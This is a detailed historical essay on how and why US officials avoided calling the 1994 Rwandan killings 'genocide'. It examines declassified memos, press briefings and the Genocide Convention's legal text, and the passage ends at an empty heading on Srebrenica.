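# The United States' avoidance of the word "genocide" during Rwanda in 1994

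## The killing in Rwanda and the treaty on genocide

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them from the country's Tutsi minority. An international tribunal later found that the killing was genocide. For the first two months, the United States government avoided that word. In late May the State Department allowed its officials to say that "acts of genocide" had occurred, and on 10 June Secretary of State Warren Christopher spoke publicly of genocide. In 1988 the United States had joined the Genocide Convention, the 1948 treaty whose parties promise to prevent and punish genocide. Critics have argued ever since that officials avoided the word because of that duty.

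### From the plane crash to the rebel victory

Most Rwandans are Hutu. The 1991 census put the Tutsi at 8.4 per cent of the population. In August 1993, after three years of civil war, the Hutu-led government of President Juvénal Habyarimana signed a power-sharing agreement at Arusha in Tanzania with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel movement led by Tutsi exiles. On 5 October the UN Security Council created a peacekeeping mission, UNAMIR, to help carry out the agreement. In December 1999 the UN published an independent inquiry into its own conduct, which found that the mission was weak from the start. Its commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, had led a survey team that thought 4,500 troops were necessary, but the Secretary-General asked for 2,548 because his staff believed the Council would refuse more. The US delegation had suggested sending 100.

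UN officials had two clear warnings. In August 1993 Waly Bacre Ndiaye, a UN human rights investigator, reported that attackers were singling out Tutsi solely for their ethnicity, and he discussed whether the Genocide Convention might apply. On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant inside the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. The man had orders to register all Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to raid the militia's arms cache. Headquarters forbade the raid, saying it exceeded the mission's mandate, and told him to take the matter to Habyarimana.

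On the evening of 6 April, attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane as it came in to land at Kigali, killing everyone on board. Responsibility remains in dispute; Ferroggiaro (2001), in *The US and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*, a collection of declassified American documents, judged Hutu extremists in the army and government the likely culprits. Within an hour, the Presidential Guard had set up its first roadblock. The next morning, soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, a Hutu who opposed the extremists, and killed ten Belgian peacekeepers from the group sent to guard her. Dallaire's informant had described a plan to kill Belgian troops so that Belgium would pull out. After the killings, Belgium withdrew its troops and then lobbied the Council to withdraw the whole mission. About 2,000 people had taken refuge with Belgian peacekeepers at a Kigali school. When the peacekeepers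 left on 11 April, the soldiers and militiamen waiting outside massacred many of those left behind.

The Council voted on 21 April to cut UNAMIR to about 270. According to the United Nations inquiry, the United States had at first been willing to accept only a full withdrawal. On 29 April Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, citing an estimate of 200,000 dead, asked the Council to reconsider. The Council did not approve a new force of 5,500 and an arms embargo until 17 May. Governments then failed to supply the soldiers, and on 25 July the force stood at 550. Meanwhile, France offered to intervene, and the Council authorised a French-led operation on 22 June, with five members abstaining. In Ferroggiaro's account, the French troops saved tens of thousands of Tutsi but also let many of the organisers escape. The RPF's advance ended the killing. The rebels took Kigali on 4 July and by 18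 July held everything outside the French zone.

The inquiry concluded that 2,500 peacekeepers should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres in April. Dallaire told a Belgian Senate commission that his mission had neither the equipment nor the training to intervene. The two statements are compatible because the inquiry was describing what a force of that size should be able to do, while Dallaire was describing the force he actually received.

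### How many people died

All the serious estimates of the Tutsi death toll subtract the number of Tutsi alive after the genocide from the number alive before April. Neither number is firm. An unknown number of Tutsi had registered as Hutu to escape discrimination. *Numbers*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's history of the genocide, starts from 657,000 Tutsi, a projection from the 1991 census, and subtracts 150,000 survivors to get 507,000 dead, about 77 per cent of the Tutsi population. Verpoorten (2014), in *Rwanda*, started from 811,941 Tutsi and reached 512,000 or 662,000 dead, depending on whether 300,000 or 150,000 survived.

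The inquiry used the figure of 800,000, which is probably the most familiar. Human Rights Watch traced a figure of that size to a UN expert's estimate of Rwanda's total population loss, which included deaths from causes other than the genocide. A UN commission of experts, in a December 1994 report quoted in the journal ROAPE, gave 500,000 and added that some reliable estimates came close to a million. Rwanda's government counts more than a million. The Society Pages, a sociology site that compared the published estimates, treats the government's figure as an outlier, with most others near 500,000 Tutsi dead. The RPF also killed people, between 25,000 and 45,000 from April to August 1994 according to an investigator named Gersony. Human Rights Watch could neither confirm nor revise that range but thought it far more likely than claims of hundreds of thousands.

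### Somalia and the new American rules on peacekeeping

Recent events in Somalia had shaped the American position in the Council. On 3 and 4 October 1993, militiamen in Mogadishu killed eighteen American soldiers who were fighting in support of a UN operation. The Council created UNAMIR the next day. UN peacekeeping had grown from about 15,000 troops in 1988 to almost 80,000, and Foreign Policy In Focus, a think-tank project, dates the Clinton administration's retreat from it to the anger in Congress after Somalia. Somalia made other governments cautious too. When the Council debated reinforcing UNAMIR in April 1994, Britain argued that Somalia had shown how quickly conditions on the ground could become dangerous.

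President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 25 (PDD-25) on 3 May 1994, four weeks into the killing. It therefore cannot explain the vote of 21 April, although the review behind it had been running for more than a year and the caution it expressed was already policy. The public summary, the White House's *Clinton Administration Policy on Reforming Multilateral Peace Operations* (1994), set three levels of scrutiny:

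- Before voting for any UN mission, officials were to consider whether it advanced American interests, whether it had clear objectives and an end in sight, whether troops and money were available, and whether the consequences of inaction were unacceptable. For traditional peacekeeping, a ceasefire and the consent of the parties should come first.
- Before sending Americans, they were also to ask whether the risks were acceptable, whether the mission would fail without the United States, and whether Congress and the public would support it.
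- Before sending Americans into likely combat, they needed a commitment of sufficient forces and a plan to win decisively.

On paper, the directive left room for American support for a UN operation in Rwanda. An "urgent humanitarian disaster coupled with violence" counted as a threat to peace, and the summary described the factors as an aid to judgement, with none decisive alone. The classified text, the White House's *U.S. Policy on Reforming Multilateral Peace Operations* (1994), more bluntly ruled out American support for UN involvement that was not viable or that would interfere with US interests. In practice, Rwanda had no ceasefire, no consenting government and few countries offering troops. American diplomats followed the directive closely when they proposed amendments to the May resolution. They wanted the parties' consent, a delay to the later phases of deployment, and a revised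 plan that took account of available resources.

The listed factors do not include genocide, so an official could use them to weigh the scale of the killing without deciding what to call it. The word mattered because of a different document, the treaty on genocide.

### The word and the Convention

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish lawyer who lost 49 relatives in the Holocaust, coined "genocide" in 1944 from the Greek *genos* (race) and the Latin *-cide* (killing). *By Any Other Name*, Buchwald and Keith's 2019 study of American practice for the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, describes his subsequent campaign for a treaty. The UN General Assembly adopted one on 9 December 1948, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1986. Elie Wiesel, the museum's founding chairman, welcomed the vote while conceding that "a law on genocide will not stop future attempts to commit genocide".

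Four articles matter here. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2023), an anniversary edition, contains their text.

The duty comes from Article I, in which the parties confirm that genocide is a crime under international law "which they undertake to prevent and to ...". The duty applies in war as well as in peace, so the renewed fighting between the RPF and the Rwandan army did not weaken it. How much a distant state must do to "prevent" genocide is disputed.

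Article II contains the definition, which has two parts. The first is an act, and there are five:

- killing members of the group
- causing them "serious bodily or mental harm"
- imposing "conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction"
- taking measures meant to prevent births
- forcibly transferring the group's children to another group

The second part of the definition requires the perpetrator to act "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnical ...". The words "as such" mean that the perpetrator picks out the victims because they belong to the group. The article sets no minimum number of deaths. The killing of Tutsi families at the roadblocks was genocide. The murder of Uwilingiyimana, a Hutu whom soldiers killed for her politics, would not be genocide by itself, because the article does not cover political groups.

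The hard part of establishing genocide during a massacre is showing intent, and an official who wants more time can always ask for more evidence of it. Officials can also describe the crime without naming it. On 30 April 1994 the Security Council, unable to agree on the word "genocide", issued a statement on Rwanda that quoted the Convention's definition almost directly.

Article III makes five things punishable: genocide itself, conspiracy to commit it, "direct and public incitement" to it, attempt, and complicity. The incitement provision clearly applied in Rwanda, where announcers on extremist radio urged listeners to kill and often gave the names and whereabouts of targets.

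Under Article VIII, any party "may call upon the competent organs of the United Nations" to take whatever action under the UN Charter they "consider appropriate" to prevent and suppress "acts of genocide". This allows states to appeal to the UN but doesn't require them to, and it leaves the response to the Council's discretion. The phrase "acts of genocide", which American officials would later use as an evasion, was already in the treaty. Other governments also found the phrase useful. According to the inquiry, the first draft of the Council's resolution of 8 June, which the United States had introduced, used "genocide", and the members changed it to "acts of genocide" after China objected.

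Anyone who wanted to condemn the killing strongly could also have used two related terms, "crimes against humanity" and "ethnic cleansing". Crimes against humanity are grave crimes, such as murder, committed in a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. A prosecutor has to prove the attack and the perpetrator's knowledge of it, but not an intent to destroy a group, and the victims can be any civilians. Ethnic cleansing, an expression from the Yugoslav wars of the early 1990s, means driving a group out of a territory by force or terror. No treaty makes it a separate crime, though the acts involved are usually crimes under other names. It differs from genocide in that the aim is to remove the group, not destroy it, but the same campaign can involve both.

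Both terms described much of what was happening in Rwanda, but neither carried the same weight as "genocide". In 1994 no general treaty required states to prevent crimes against humanity the way Article I of the Genocide Convention requires them to prevent genocide. Buchwald and Keith add that people tend to see atrocities outside the definition of genocide as less serious. They think this view is mistaken, but say it is why campaigners press for the word even where genocide is difficult to prove.

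The RPF rebels called the massacres genocide as early as 13 April, in a statement, and Secretary-General Boutros-Ghali did so on American television on 4 May. Neither was a party to the Convention, and the RPF also had good reason to want its enemy condemned. Several of the governments that were parties avoided the word, and the United Nations inquiry attributed their reluctance to "a lack of will to act". Human Rights Watch's *Leave None to Tell the Story* similarly charged that the major powers protested little "lest condemnation lead to calls for action".

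It is unclear from these accusations whether the treaty itself made governments avoid the word. Governments that had already decided to stay out of Rwanda might have avoided it whatever the treaty contained, because it was embarrassing. Or the undertaking in Article I may have done some harm by giving officials a reason to put off a description they would otherwise have accepted. If so, any rule that obliges someone to act once a crisis is named could make officials slower to name it.

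## What US officials wrote and said, April to June 1994

Declassified papers show when American officials began to use the word "genocide" among themselves, and press transcripts show what they were telling the public in the same weeks. Analysts were using the word by late April. Secretary of State Warren Christopher allowed his officials to say "acts of genocide" on 21 May and used the word "genocide" on its own on 10 June. He then went back to "acts of genocide" and did not drop the phrase for good until 30 June.

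### The first three weeks

Washington lost its own reporting from Rwanda on 10 April, four days after the plane crash, when American diplomats closed the embassy in Kigali and left. The embassy had been small, with no CIA officer or defence attaché of its own. Ferroggiaro (2004), in *The U.S. and the Genocide in Rwanda 1994*, a companion collection on what information officials had, names the ambassador and his deputy as Washington's main sources there. Officials still received information from French, Belgian and Canadian diplomats, and the US mission to the United Nations in New York talked to UN staff and to the RPF. The State Department's Africa bureau sent a daily update to Christopher or whoever was standing in for him.

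Officials were frank with each other about the scale from the start. On 11 April Pentagon analysts wrote talking points on Rwanda, apparently for a dinner between Frank Wisner, the Pentagon's third-ranking official, and former secretary of state Henry Kissinger. Ferroggiaro quotes their forecast that if the peace process failed, "a massive bloodbath (hundreds of thousands of deaths)" would follow, and the United States would stay out "until peace is restored". The analysts had the order of magnitude right, but a death toll alone does not settle whether a massacre is genocide.

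The legal term came up a day later, on 12 April, if David Scheffer remembers correctly. Scheffer, an American official who worked between Washington and the mission in New York, described a meeting that day in a 2012 memoir, which Buchwald and Keith cite. He wrote that officials said "acts of genocide" seemed to be unfolding but were not prepared to conclude that "genocide" was, and that he advised them the public would see no meaningful difference. His account needs some caution because he published it eighteen years later and it makes him look far-sighted. But the phrase "acts of genocide" was certainly available, because the State Department had been using it for Bosnia since the previous November.

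Buchwald and Keith think officials quickly recognised that the killing might be genocide. They cite the CIA's daily intelligence summary of 23 April and a 26 April report from the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), titled *Rwanda: Genocide and Partition*. On 28 April, staff at the mission in New York briefed Ambassador Madeleine Albright for a meeting with an RPF representative. They told her that "the vast majority" of the slaughtered civilians were Tutsi and that the RPF was not responsible for the atrocities.

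Analysts described the killing in different ways. On 29 April an analyst wrote in an INR assessment that the plan seemed to have been "to wipe out any RPF ally or potential ally" and so make a takeover by the RPF and the Tutsi harder. That is a political purpose, and the Genocide Convention does not protect political groups. The political and ethnic readings overlapped in practice, because the killers treated any Tutsi as a potential ally of the RPF. Still, an official who wanted to argue in April that the intent was unclear could have found some support in his own department's reporting.

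On 22 April, at the urging of Human Rights Watch, the White House press secretary issued a statement that named four Rwandan military leaders and called on them to "end the violence". Ferroggiaro thinks this was probably the only time senior officials in Washington paid even brief attention to the men involved in the genocide.

### The end of April

By 28 April, the Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and *The Washington Post* had all used the word "genocide", according to Tom Blanton. He chaired a session of a 2014 conference where former diplomats went through their cables from the crisis. His remarks are in the transcript, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Inside the UN Security Council, April*.

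At the State Department's briefing that day, a reporter asked the spokeswoman, Christine Shelley, whether the events in Rwanda could be genocide. She replied that the term had "a very precise legal meaning", and added that using it was "not strictly a legal determination" because there were "other factors in there, as well". She said the department had to know as much as possible about the facts before it began to use the word. *Refusing to Call It Genocide*, a 2014 Democracy Now! broadcast, reproduces the exchange from a television documentary. It also includes a 1994 clip of Albright answering a reporter who asked why nobody was invoking the Convention. She said that, as horrendous as the events were, there was "a definitional question".

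Shelley did not explain the other factors, but one appears in a State Department memo of the same date, headed "Rwanda: Is it 'genocide' within the meaning of the 1948 Genocide Convention?" The memo warned that using the word could raise "the political expectation" that the government would "do something". It said that Christopher had personally made the decisions about applying the label to the former Yugoslavia for that reason.

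The Security Council also argued over the word. On 28 April the Czech ambassador, Karel Kovanda, submitted a draft resolution that centred on genocide, and the members set out their positions on using the term. Two days later they settled for a statement by the Council's president. It recalled that killing members of an ethnic group with the intention of destroying the group, wholly or partly, is a crime punishable under international law. That sentence did not use the word "genocide", but anyone who knew the Genocide Convention could recognise the definition in Article II. It included one of the article's five acts, one of its four kinds of protected group, and the intent to destroy. The sentence mentioned punishment but not the prevention of the crime.

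The statement was an evasion for some governments but a partial success for those that wanted the Council to act. Buchwald and Keith explain that these members had pressed for wording that would at least allude to genocide, because it would stress the gravity of the killing and strengthen their position.

The released record does not support the claim that Washington kept "genocide" out of the April statement. At the 2014 conference, Scheffer observed that the United States had not opposed the word on 28 April, at least in the cables that the participants had in front of them. However, the lack of recorded opposition in those cables is weak evidence that there was none, and Scheffer had served in the government he was describing.

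### The "do something" line

The most quoted sentence about the American avoidance of the word "genocide" comes from a Pentagon discussion paper dated 1 May. The office responsible for the Middle East and Africa wrote it to record a meeting of working-level staff, who included Joint Staff planners and specialists in African affairs, refugees, public affairs and special operations. Ferroggiaro describes the paper as full of cautions against committing the United States to action. On genocide, the note-taker wrote "Be Careful" and explained that "Legal at State was worried about this yesterday" because a "Genocide finding could commit USG [the US government] to 'do something'".

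In this sentence, a Pentagon official was passing on a worry that a State Department lawyer had raised the day before, but writers often credit it to the State Department itself. Democracy Now! introduced it as a line from a State Department document and replaced the middle of the passage with an ellipsis, which cut the words showing that someone outside the department was reporting what the lawyer had said. Links' *Rwanda/Darfur* (2011), a reposted notice about an article on Darfur, wrongly called the line a 1994 "finding" that using the term would force the United States to act.

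The published wording varies too. Ferroggiaro's transcription has "do something", while Democracy Now! and the notice both have "actually do something". The longer version was probably circulating by 2003, when John Shattuck, a former State Department assistant secretary for human rights, put "to actually do something" in quotation marks in his memoir. The extra word makes the sentence sound more sarcastic but does not change the worry it describes.

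The source of the sentence in the Pentagon paper matters because people use that sentence as evidence that the Convention itself frightened officials. It would be close to a legal opinion if a State Department lawyer had written it, but it is second-hand, and the note-taker may have made the wording stronger than what he heard. The State Department memo of 28 April, written three days before the Pentagon paper, also used the words "do something", but it was describing what people would expect of the government, while the Pentagon paper described the government committing itself. A listener from another department could easily have mistaken a lawyer's political concern for a legal one. Three weeks after the Pentagon paper, the State Department's lawyers advised in writing that a finding of genocide would have no "particular legal consequences" for the United States.

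### The evidence in May

Outsiders were now directly asking the United States to use the word. On 3 May the US Committee for Refugees, a private organisation, called on it to formally declare the massacres genocide, as a step towards forceful international action. The Vatican asked Washington to join a public statement that would use the term. Early that month the historian Alison Des Forges, who sat on the board of Human Rights Watch's Africa division, testified to a House subcommittee. She was more interested in action than in the term, and evidently knew that officials found it difficult. "Let's not deal with the word if the word is troublesome," she told the members, but she added that the killing was genocide.

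The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, produced a secret report on 9 May about the RPF's offensive. Its analysts wrote that the Presidential Guard had begun the "systematic execution" of prominent Tutsi and moderate Hutu almost as soon as Habyarimana died, and that senior figures in the interim government were directing the violence. They described the army as pursuing a "genocide" meant to destroy "the leadership of the Tutsi community".

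Ferroggiaro points out that the analysts who wrote this report distinguished the organised killing of civilians from the war between the army and the rebels, which many official statements at the time did not. Officials who spoke publicly of fighting and ceasefires blurred the two, even though their own intelligence service had separated them. The report was still narrower than the definition that lawyers would apply a week later, because it named the target as the Tutsi leadership and not the Tutsi as a people. Intent to destroy a group's leaders can amount to intent to destroy the group "in part", but showing this requires a legal argument, and the agency's analysts were not writing as lawyers.

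The State Department finally had to decide whether to use the word "genocide" because Canada had proposed a special session of the UN Commission on Human Rights on Rwanda, to open in Geneva on 24 May. Somebody was bound to propose a resolution containing the word, and the American delegation would have to accept it or object. On 13 May the US mission in Geneva asked Washington for "prompt guidance" on "whether the massacres in Rwanda can be labeled as genocide".

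Joan Donoghue, the assistant legal adviser for African affairs, drafted the legal analysis, dated 16 May, which applied the Genocide Convention's definition to Rwanda. She wrote that there was "little question" that people there had committed acts listed in the treaty. Most of the dead were Tutsi civilians, which met the requirement of a protected group. On intent, usually the hardest element to prove, she concluded that the perpetrators had apparently acted with "the requisite intent" to destroy the Tutsi in whole or in part. She added that an accurate death toll was "not critical to this analysis", so officials did not need to wait for a reliable count, which nobody in Washington had.

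Buchwald and Keith quote the legal advice that accompanied the final memo, in which the State Department's legal adviser saw a "strong basis" for finding intent and wrote that the part of the Tutsi population under attack "can readily be considered substantial". They consider the answer to have been clear. The international tribunal later had difficulty with only one conceptual question, whether Hutu and Tutsi were distinct ethnic groups under the treaty. The department did not consider that question, so it cannot explain the delay.

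Toby Gati, the assistant secretary in charge of INR, gave a factual assessment in a secret memo of about 18 May to the Africa bureau and the legal adviser. She reported "substantial, circumstantial evidence" that senior Rwandan officials and officers were implicated in widespread, systematic killing of Tutsi and moderate Hutu. Her analysts put the dead at between 200,000 and 500,000. They saw no sign that the RPF had committed genocidal atrocities, and they thought it credible that Hutu elements in the army had killed Habyarimana to block the power-sharing agreement. The memo's title, "Rwanda – Geneva Convention Violations", was an odd slip, since the Geneva Conventions govern conduct in war and a different treaty defines genocide.

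The only cautious word in her conclusion, "circumstantial," applied to the responsibility of particular leaders. The lawyers had already answered the separate question of whether genocide had taken place.

### From "genocide has occurred" to "acts of genocide have occurred"

Two versions of the decision memo circulated in the department. The earlier one, dated 16 May like the legal analysis, asked Christopher to approve the statement that "genocide has occurred". The later version changed this to "acts of genocide have occurred". Buchwald and Keith date the final text to 20 May. Ferroggiaro dates both the text and Christopher's authorisation to 21 May, so officials may have finished the memo on one day and received his approval the next.

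Four officials sent the final memo, headed "Has Genocide Occurred in Rwanda?": the assistant secretaries George Moose (African affairs), Shattuck (human rights) and Douglas Bennet (international organisations), and the legal adviser, Conrad Harper. It reached Christopher through two under secretaries, Peter Tarnoff and Tim Wirth. The four asked him what American officials could say about genocide, rather than for a finding on whether it had happened. The memo is the only one of its kind on any country that the government has released, and Buchwald and Keith treat it as the main evidence of how genocide determinations came about in the 1990s.

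The four gave two reasons. First, the American delegation at the Geneva meeting needed to be able to press for "a strong resolution condemning the violence and calling for action". The second reason, which was unusually candid, concerned the department's reputation. If officials went on avoiding the label, their "credibility will be undermined with human rights groups and the general public", who might ask "how much evidence we can legitimately require before coming to a policy conclusion".

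Citing what the memo called "the stark facts in Rwanda", Christopher authorized department officials to state publicly that "acts of genocide have occurred". He also authorized delegations to international bodies to agree to resolutions declaring that "genocide" had occurred, wording that department spokespeople were not free to use.

It is not known who weakened the wording between 16 and 21 May. The drafters had compromised before the memo reached Christopher, so the final text does not record who had disagreed with whom. The only reason visible in the memo is consistency with Bosnia, for which the department already used "acts of genocide". The evidence had not become weaker, since Gati's memo arrived in those same days and supported the stronger wording, and the legal advice had not changed. Shattuck, who had signed the weaker text, later wrote that he was "sickened by this debate over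 terminology".

Under the Convention, killing counts as an act of genocide only if the killer intends to destroy the group, and killing with that intent is genocide. Buchwald and Keith therefore think it tautological that if acts of genocide have occurred in a country, genocide has too. The released papers contain several attempts to distinguish "acts of genocide" from "genocide". One was that only some of the killing in Rwanda was genocide. This is true, as the murder of Hutu politicians shows, but the Nazis also killed many people for other reasons during the Holocaust years, and nobody concludes that the Holocaust was merely "acts of genocide". Another, in press guidance of 16 June, was that "acts of genocide" stressed the responsibility of individuals. In the same guidance, the department told its Africa officials that choosing one term over the other had "no legal significance".

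### Geneva and New York

On 24 May, the day the session opened, the department cabled its delegation in Geneva instructions that were narrower than the original permission. The delegates could accept wording to the effect that "some, but not all of the killings in Rwanda are genocide", but they were not to agree that any specific incident was genocide. They were also to speak of "possible acts of genocide" and explain that the United States was waiting for the findings of a new UN investigator.

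Christopher had approved the statement that acts of genocide "have occurred", without the word "possible" or any reference to an investigator. Buchwald and Keith observe that neither the limits of his authorisation nor any doubt in the legal analysis called for the extra hedging. Officials below the secretary had evidently become used to being cautious about the word, and they remained so despite his instruction to be somewhat plainer.

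Ferroggiaro records that during the session of 24 and 25 May the American delegation acknowledged that "acts of genocide" had occurred. Either the delegates went further than their instructions or his summary omits the word "possible". This appears to be the first official public use of the phrase for Rwanda. Some accounts put it earlier. On Democracy Now!, a researcher from the National Security Archive, which published the declassified papers, dated the first public use of "acts of genocide" to the end of April and the secretary's use of "genocide" to the beginning of May. Both dates are about a month too early, and they make it seem that the public admission came almost as soon as the private one.

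According to the United Nations inquiry, the draft resolution that American diplomats introduced in the Security Council in early June used the word "genocide" without qualification. Christopher's authorisation allowed this in the text of a resolution, but spokesmen in Washington were still under instructions to avoid the word.

### 10 June

On 10 June, *The New York Times* reported those instructions on its front page. Douglas Jehl wrote that the State Department and the National Security Council had drafted guidance telling spokesmen to say only that "acts of genocide may have occurred". He also reported that some senior officials believed the killing was genocide, even though they were avoiding the word. With "may have", the wording he quoted was weaker than the formula Christopher had approved three weeks before, and closer to the language of the Geneva cable.

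At the State Department's briefing that day, Shelley used stronger wording, saying, "We have every reason to believe that acts of genocide have occurred." Alan Elsner of Reuters asked how many acts of genocide it took to make genocide. Shelley replied that she was not in a position to answer that question. American RadioWorks' *The Few Who Stayed*, a public-radio documentary, gives the exchange in almost the same words as Democracy Now!, so the quotation is better supported than the Pentagon line.

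Elsner's next question, which is less famous but did more damage, was whether Shelley had specific guidance never to use "genocide" on its own but always to put "acts of" in front of it. Shelley answered that she had guidance, which she tried to use as best she could, and that there were "formulations" the department was trying to use consistently. Her answer in effect confirmed Jehl's story. It also left her with nothing to say about the difference between the terms, which her own department had not settled. Buchwald and Keith find it hard to imagine what a persuasive reply would have been.

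That evening in Istanbul, Christopher met the press with the Russian foreign minister. A reporter asked him whether the events in Rwanda were genocide. He began with the approved phrase, which he called "the operative term" from a legal standpoint. Then he said that if there was "any particular magic in calling it genocide", he had "no hesitancy in saying that". The front-page story is more likely to have prompted him than Shelley's difficulties at her briefing, because Istanbul is seven hours ahead of Washington and he may well have spoken before the briefing was over.

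This was the first time that the secretary of state had publicly applied the plain word "genocide" to Rwanda. He did so grudgingly, beginning with a condition and suggesting that the reporter was making a fuss over vocabulary. His staff did not take it as a change of policy. The following day *The Washington Post* ran a similar story, which noted that parties to the Convention were obliged to "prevent and punish" genocide. In a note to an aide about that passage, Christopher asked, "What are our obligations under this provision?" His lawyers had addressed the point in a memo he had approved three weeks earlier. He may have forgotten their advice or not read that part of the memo.

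On Monday 13 June a reporter asked a State Department spokesperson which group was committing the acts of genocide in Rwanda, and against whom. The spokesperson deferred to the UN investigator, although the department had had the answer in writing since at least mid-May. That day, according to American RadioWorks, Michael Skoler, a radio reporter travelling with the RPF, came upon a church where Tutsi had taken refuge. About thirty bodies lay around the altar, including an infant between two adults who seemed to be its parents.

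Christopher said "acts of genocide" again on 27 June, at a White House conference on Africa. At a Senate hearing on 30 June, he told the committee that he wanted to "dispel this fog". He defended the phrase on the ground that "the international treaties" used it, and then said that he had "no hesitation in saying that there was genocide in Rwanda", and in Bosnia as well. His defence was partly right, since Article VIII of the Genocide Convention does use the phrase, but the undertaking in Article I is to prevent and punish "genocide". After the hearing, American officials generally left out the "acts of".

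### Counting the days

How long the government took depends on where the count begins and on which of Christopher's statements ends it.

| Starting point | Days to the authorisation of 21 May | Days to Christopher's remark of 10 June | Days to his Senate testimony of 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash, 6 April | 45 | 65 | 85 |
| Meeting that Scheffer recalled, 12 April | 39 | 59 | 79 |
| INR report with "genocide" in its title, 26 April | 25 | 45 | 65 |
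| Draft legal analysis, 16 May | 5 | 25 | 45 |

The row for 26 April is the fairest basis for a charge of delay because it starts from a dated document with "genocide" in its title, not from anyone's memory. Starting from the crash counts the time officials needed to discover what was happening as delay. Starting from the legal analysis is most generous to officials, but still leaves 25 days between a lawyer's conclusion that the definition fitted and the secretary's first use of the plain word "genocide".

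After the mission in Geneva asked for guidance, the department took eight days to collect legal and factual advice, argue over it and get Christopher's decision. It could presumably have done the same in late April, when INR was already using the word and an official had written a memo on whether it applied. As far as the released papers show, nobody asked Christopher to decide until a meeting abroad required an answer. A lack of evidence does not explain the further twenty days before his remark in Istanbul, because the advice he had approved in May already supported everything he said in June.

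## Whether saying "genocide" created a legal duty

Government lawyers wrote that calling the killing genocide would not legally oblige the United States to act, although such an obligation is the usual explanation for the delay. Ferroggiaro points out that, according to the memo Christopher approved on 21 May, neither "genocide" nor "acts of genocide" would create a legal obligation. A White House lawyer took the same view in an email five days later.

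### The Kreczko email

Alan Kreczko was legal adviser to the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. On 26 May he advised Donald Steinberg, who handled Africa there, that a finding of genocide in Rwanda would not "create a legal obligation to take particular action". He knew that human rights groups argued the opposite, on the ground that a state that fails to act is legally an accomplice, but wrote, "We would not agree." He expected a finding to increase the political pressure to act, however.

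The email is one short paragraph with a misspelled subject line and an apology for missing a noon deadline, so it was a quick answer to a colleague rather than a worked-out opinion. It is in a folder of White House papers, the Clinton Library's *Rwanda II, 1994 [2]*. The folder's index also lists three pages of Rwanda "TPs", presumably talking points, that Steinberg sent to Susan Rice and others the same day, so Kreczko may have been helping him work out what officials could say in public. The library at first withheld the email as confidential advice and released it in 2014. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Clinton Aides Weighed Fallout Of Calling Rwanda Killing 'Genocide'* reported that the administration had "wondered what the legal consequences would be". Steinberg had evidently asked, and Kreczko's answer was reassuring on the law, but Christopher did not use the plain word "genocide" in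 public for another fifteen days.

Christopher's instructions of 21 May are further evidence against the usual explanation, that the government feared the word would bind it in law. They gave delegations voting on UN resolutions more freedom to use the plain word "genocide" than spokespeople had. A government with that fear would have restricted the delegations more, because a vote for a UN resolution is a more formal act than an answer at a press briefing.

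Some officials may still have believed that a duty existed. The Pentagon note-taker of 1 May apparently thought that State Department lawyers believed it, and Christopher was asking about his obligations as late as June. This mistaken belief could have made officials cautious in April and early May, before the lawyers gave their written advice. But it is a poor explanation for the wording of the 21 May memo, because the department's legal adviser was one of the four officials who sent it.

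### The argument from complicity

Kreczko did not name the human rights groups or set out their reasoning, but the Genocide Convention provides a legal basis for it. Article III makes complicity in genocide punishable. A bystander is not normally an accomplice, but many legal systems make an exception for someone who had a duty to step in, such as a parent who watches another adult harm a child. Article I could supply that duty. If the United States had undertaken to prevent genocide, knew that it was happening and could have hindered it, then its inaction could count as complicity.

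Complicity ordinarily means helping, and the United States was not helping the killers, which weakens the groups' argument. By their reasoning, every party to the Convention that knew about Rwanda and did little would have been an accomplice to genocide. Some campaigners claimed only a moral duty. Alison Des Forges, for example, spoke in her testimony to Congress of "the moral obligation that is incumbent upon us".

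A simpler argument rests on Article I alone. The parties undertook to prevent genocide, and the article does not limit this undertaking to their own territory, so on this argument each of them has to do something about genocide abroad. According to a later State Department memo quoted by Buchwald and Keith, the department had rejected this "expansive reading of Article I" when human rights advocates put it forward. An international court later accepted much of this reading.

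### "Acts of genocide" in the treaty

If neither wording created a duty, the State Department gained nothing in law by changing "genocide" to "acts of genocide". The text of the Convention also gives little support to the idea that the two expressions had different legal meanings. Article II defines genocide as "any of the following acts" committed with the required intent, so a single qualifying act is enough.

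Article VIII is the only operative article to use the phrase "acts of genocide". It refers to "acts of genocide or any of the other acts enumerated in article III". Genocide is the first act listed in Article III, so "acts of genocide" in Article VIII means genocide itself. Articles IV and VI, which deal with punishment and trial, use "genocide" in almost the same wording. The drafters evidently treated the two expressions as interchangeable. Article VIII also deals with prevention, so officials could not avoid the Convention's language on prevention by saying "acts of genocide".

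The best case for distinguishing "acts of genocide" from "genocide" concerns scale. In a civil war where most of the killing has political or military aims, a few militiamen in one district might set out to destroy an ethnic minority. Buchwald and Keith accept that, at least in the abstract, it would be true to say that genocide had occurred in that country, even if only a handful of low-level people intended to destroy the group. They also expect that officials would hesitate to say so. That hesitation would be reasonable, because listeners would imagine a national campaign, and "acts of genocide" would give them a more accurate picture. A UN commission of inquiry used the phrase in this way when it concluded that there had been acts of genocide against the Tutsi minority in neighbouring Burundi in 1993.

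American law does not strengthen this case, because it narrows "genocide" and "acts of genocide" equally. When the Senate consented to the Convention, it attached an understanding that the killers must intend to destroy the group "in substantial part". Congress then defined a substantial part as one so large that its loss would destroy the group as a viable entity within the country. A few isolated killers may well not intend anything on that scale, but if they don't, they have committed neither genocide nor "acts of genocide" under American law.

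The distinction is therefore one of emphasis. It can help a listener understand how widespread a crime is, but it does not define a lesser offence with lighter obligations. It also did not fit Rwanda, where the State Department's own analysts had found the killing widespread and systematic.

### The Court's ruling on Srebrenica

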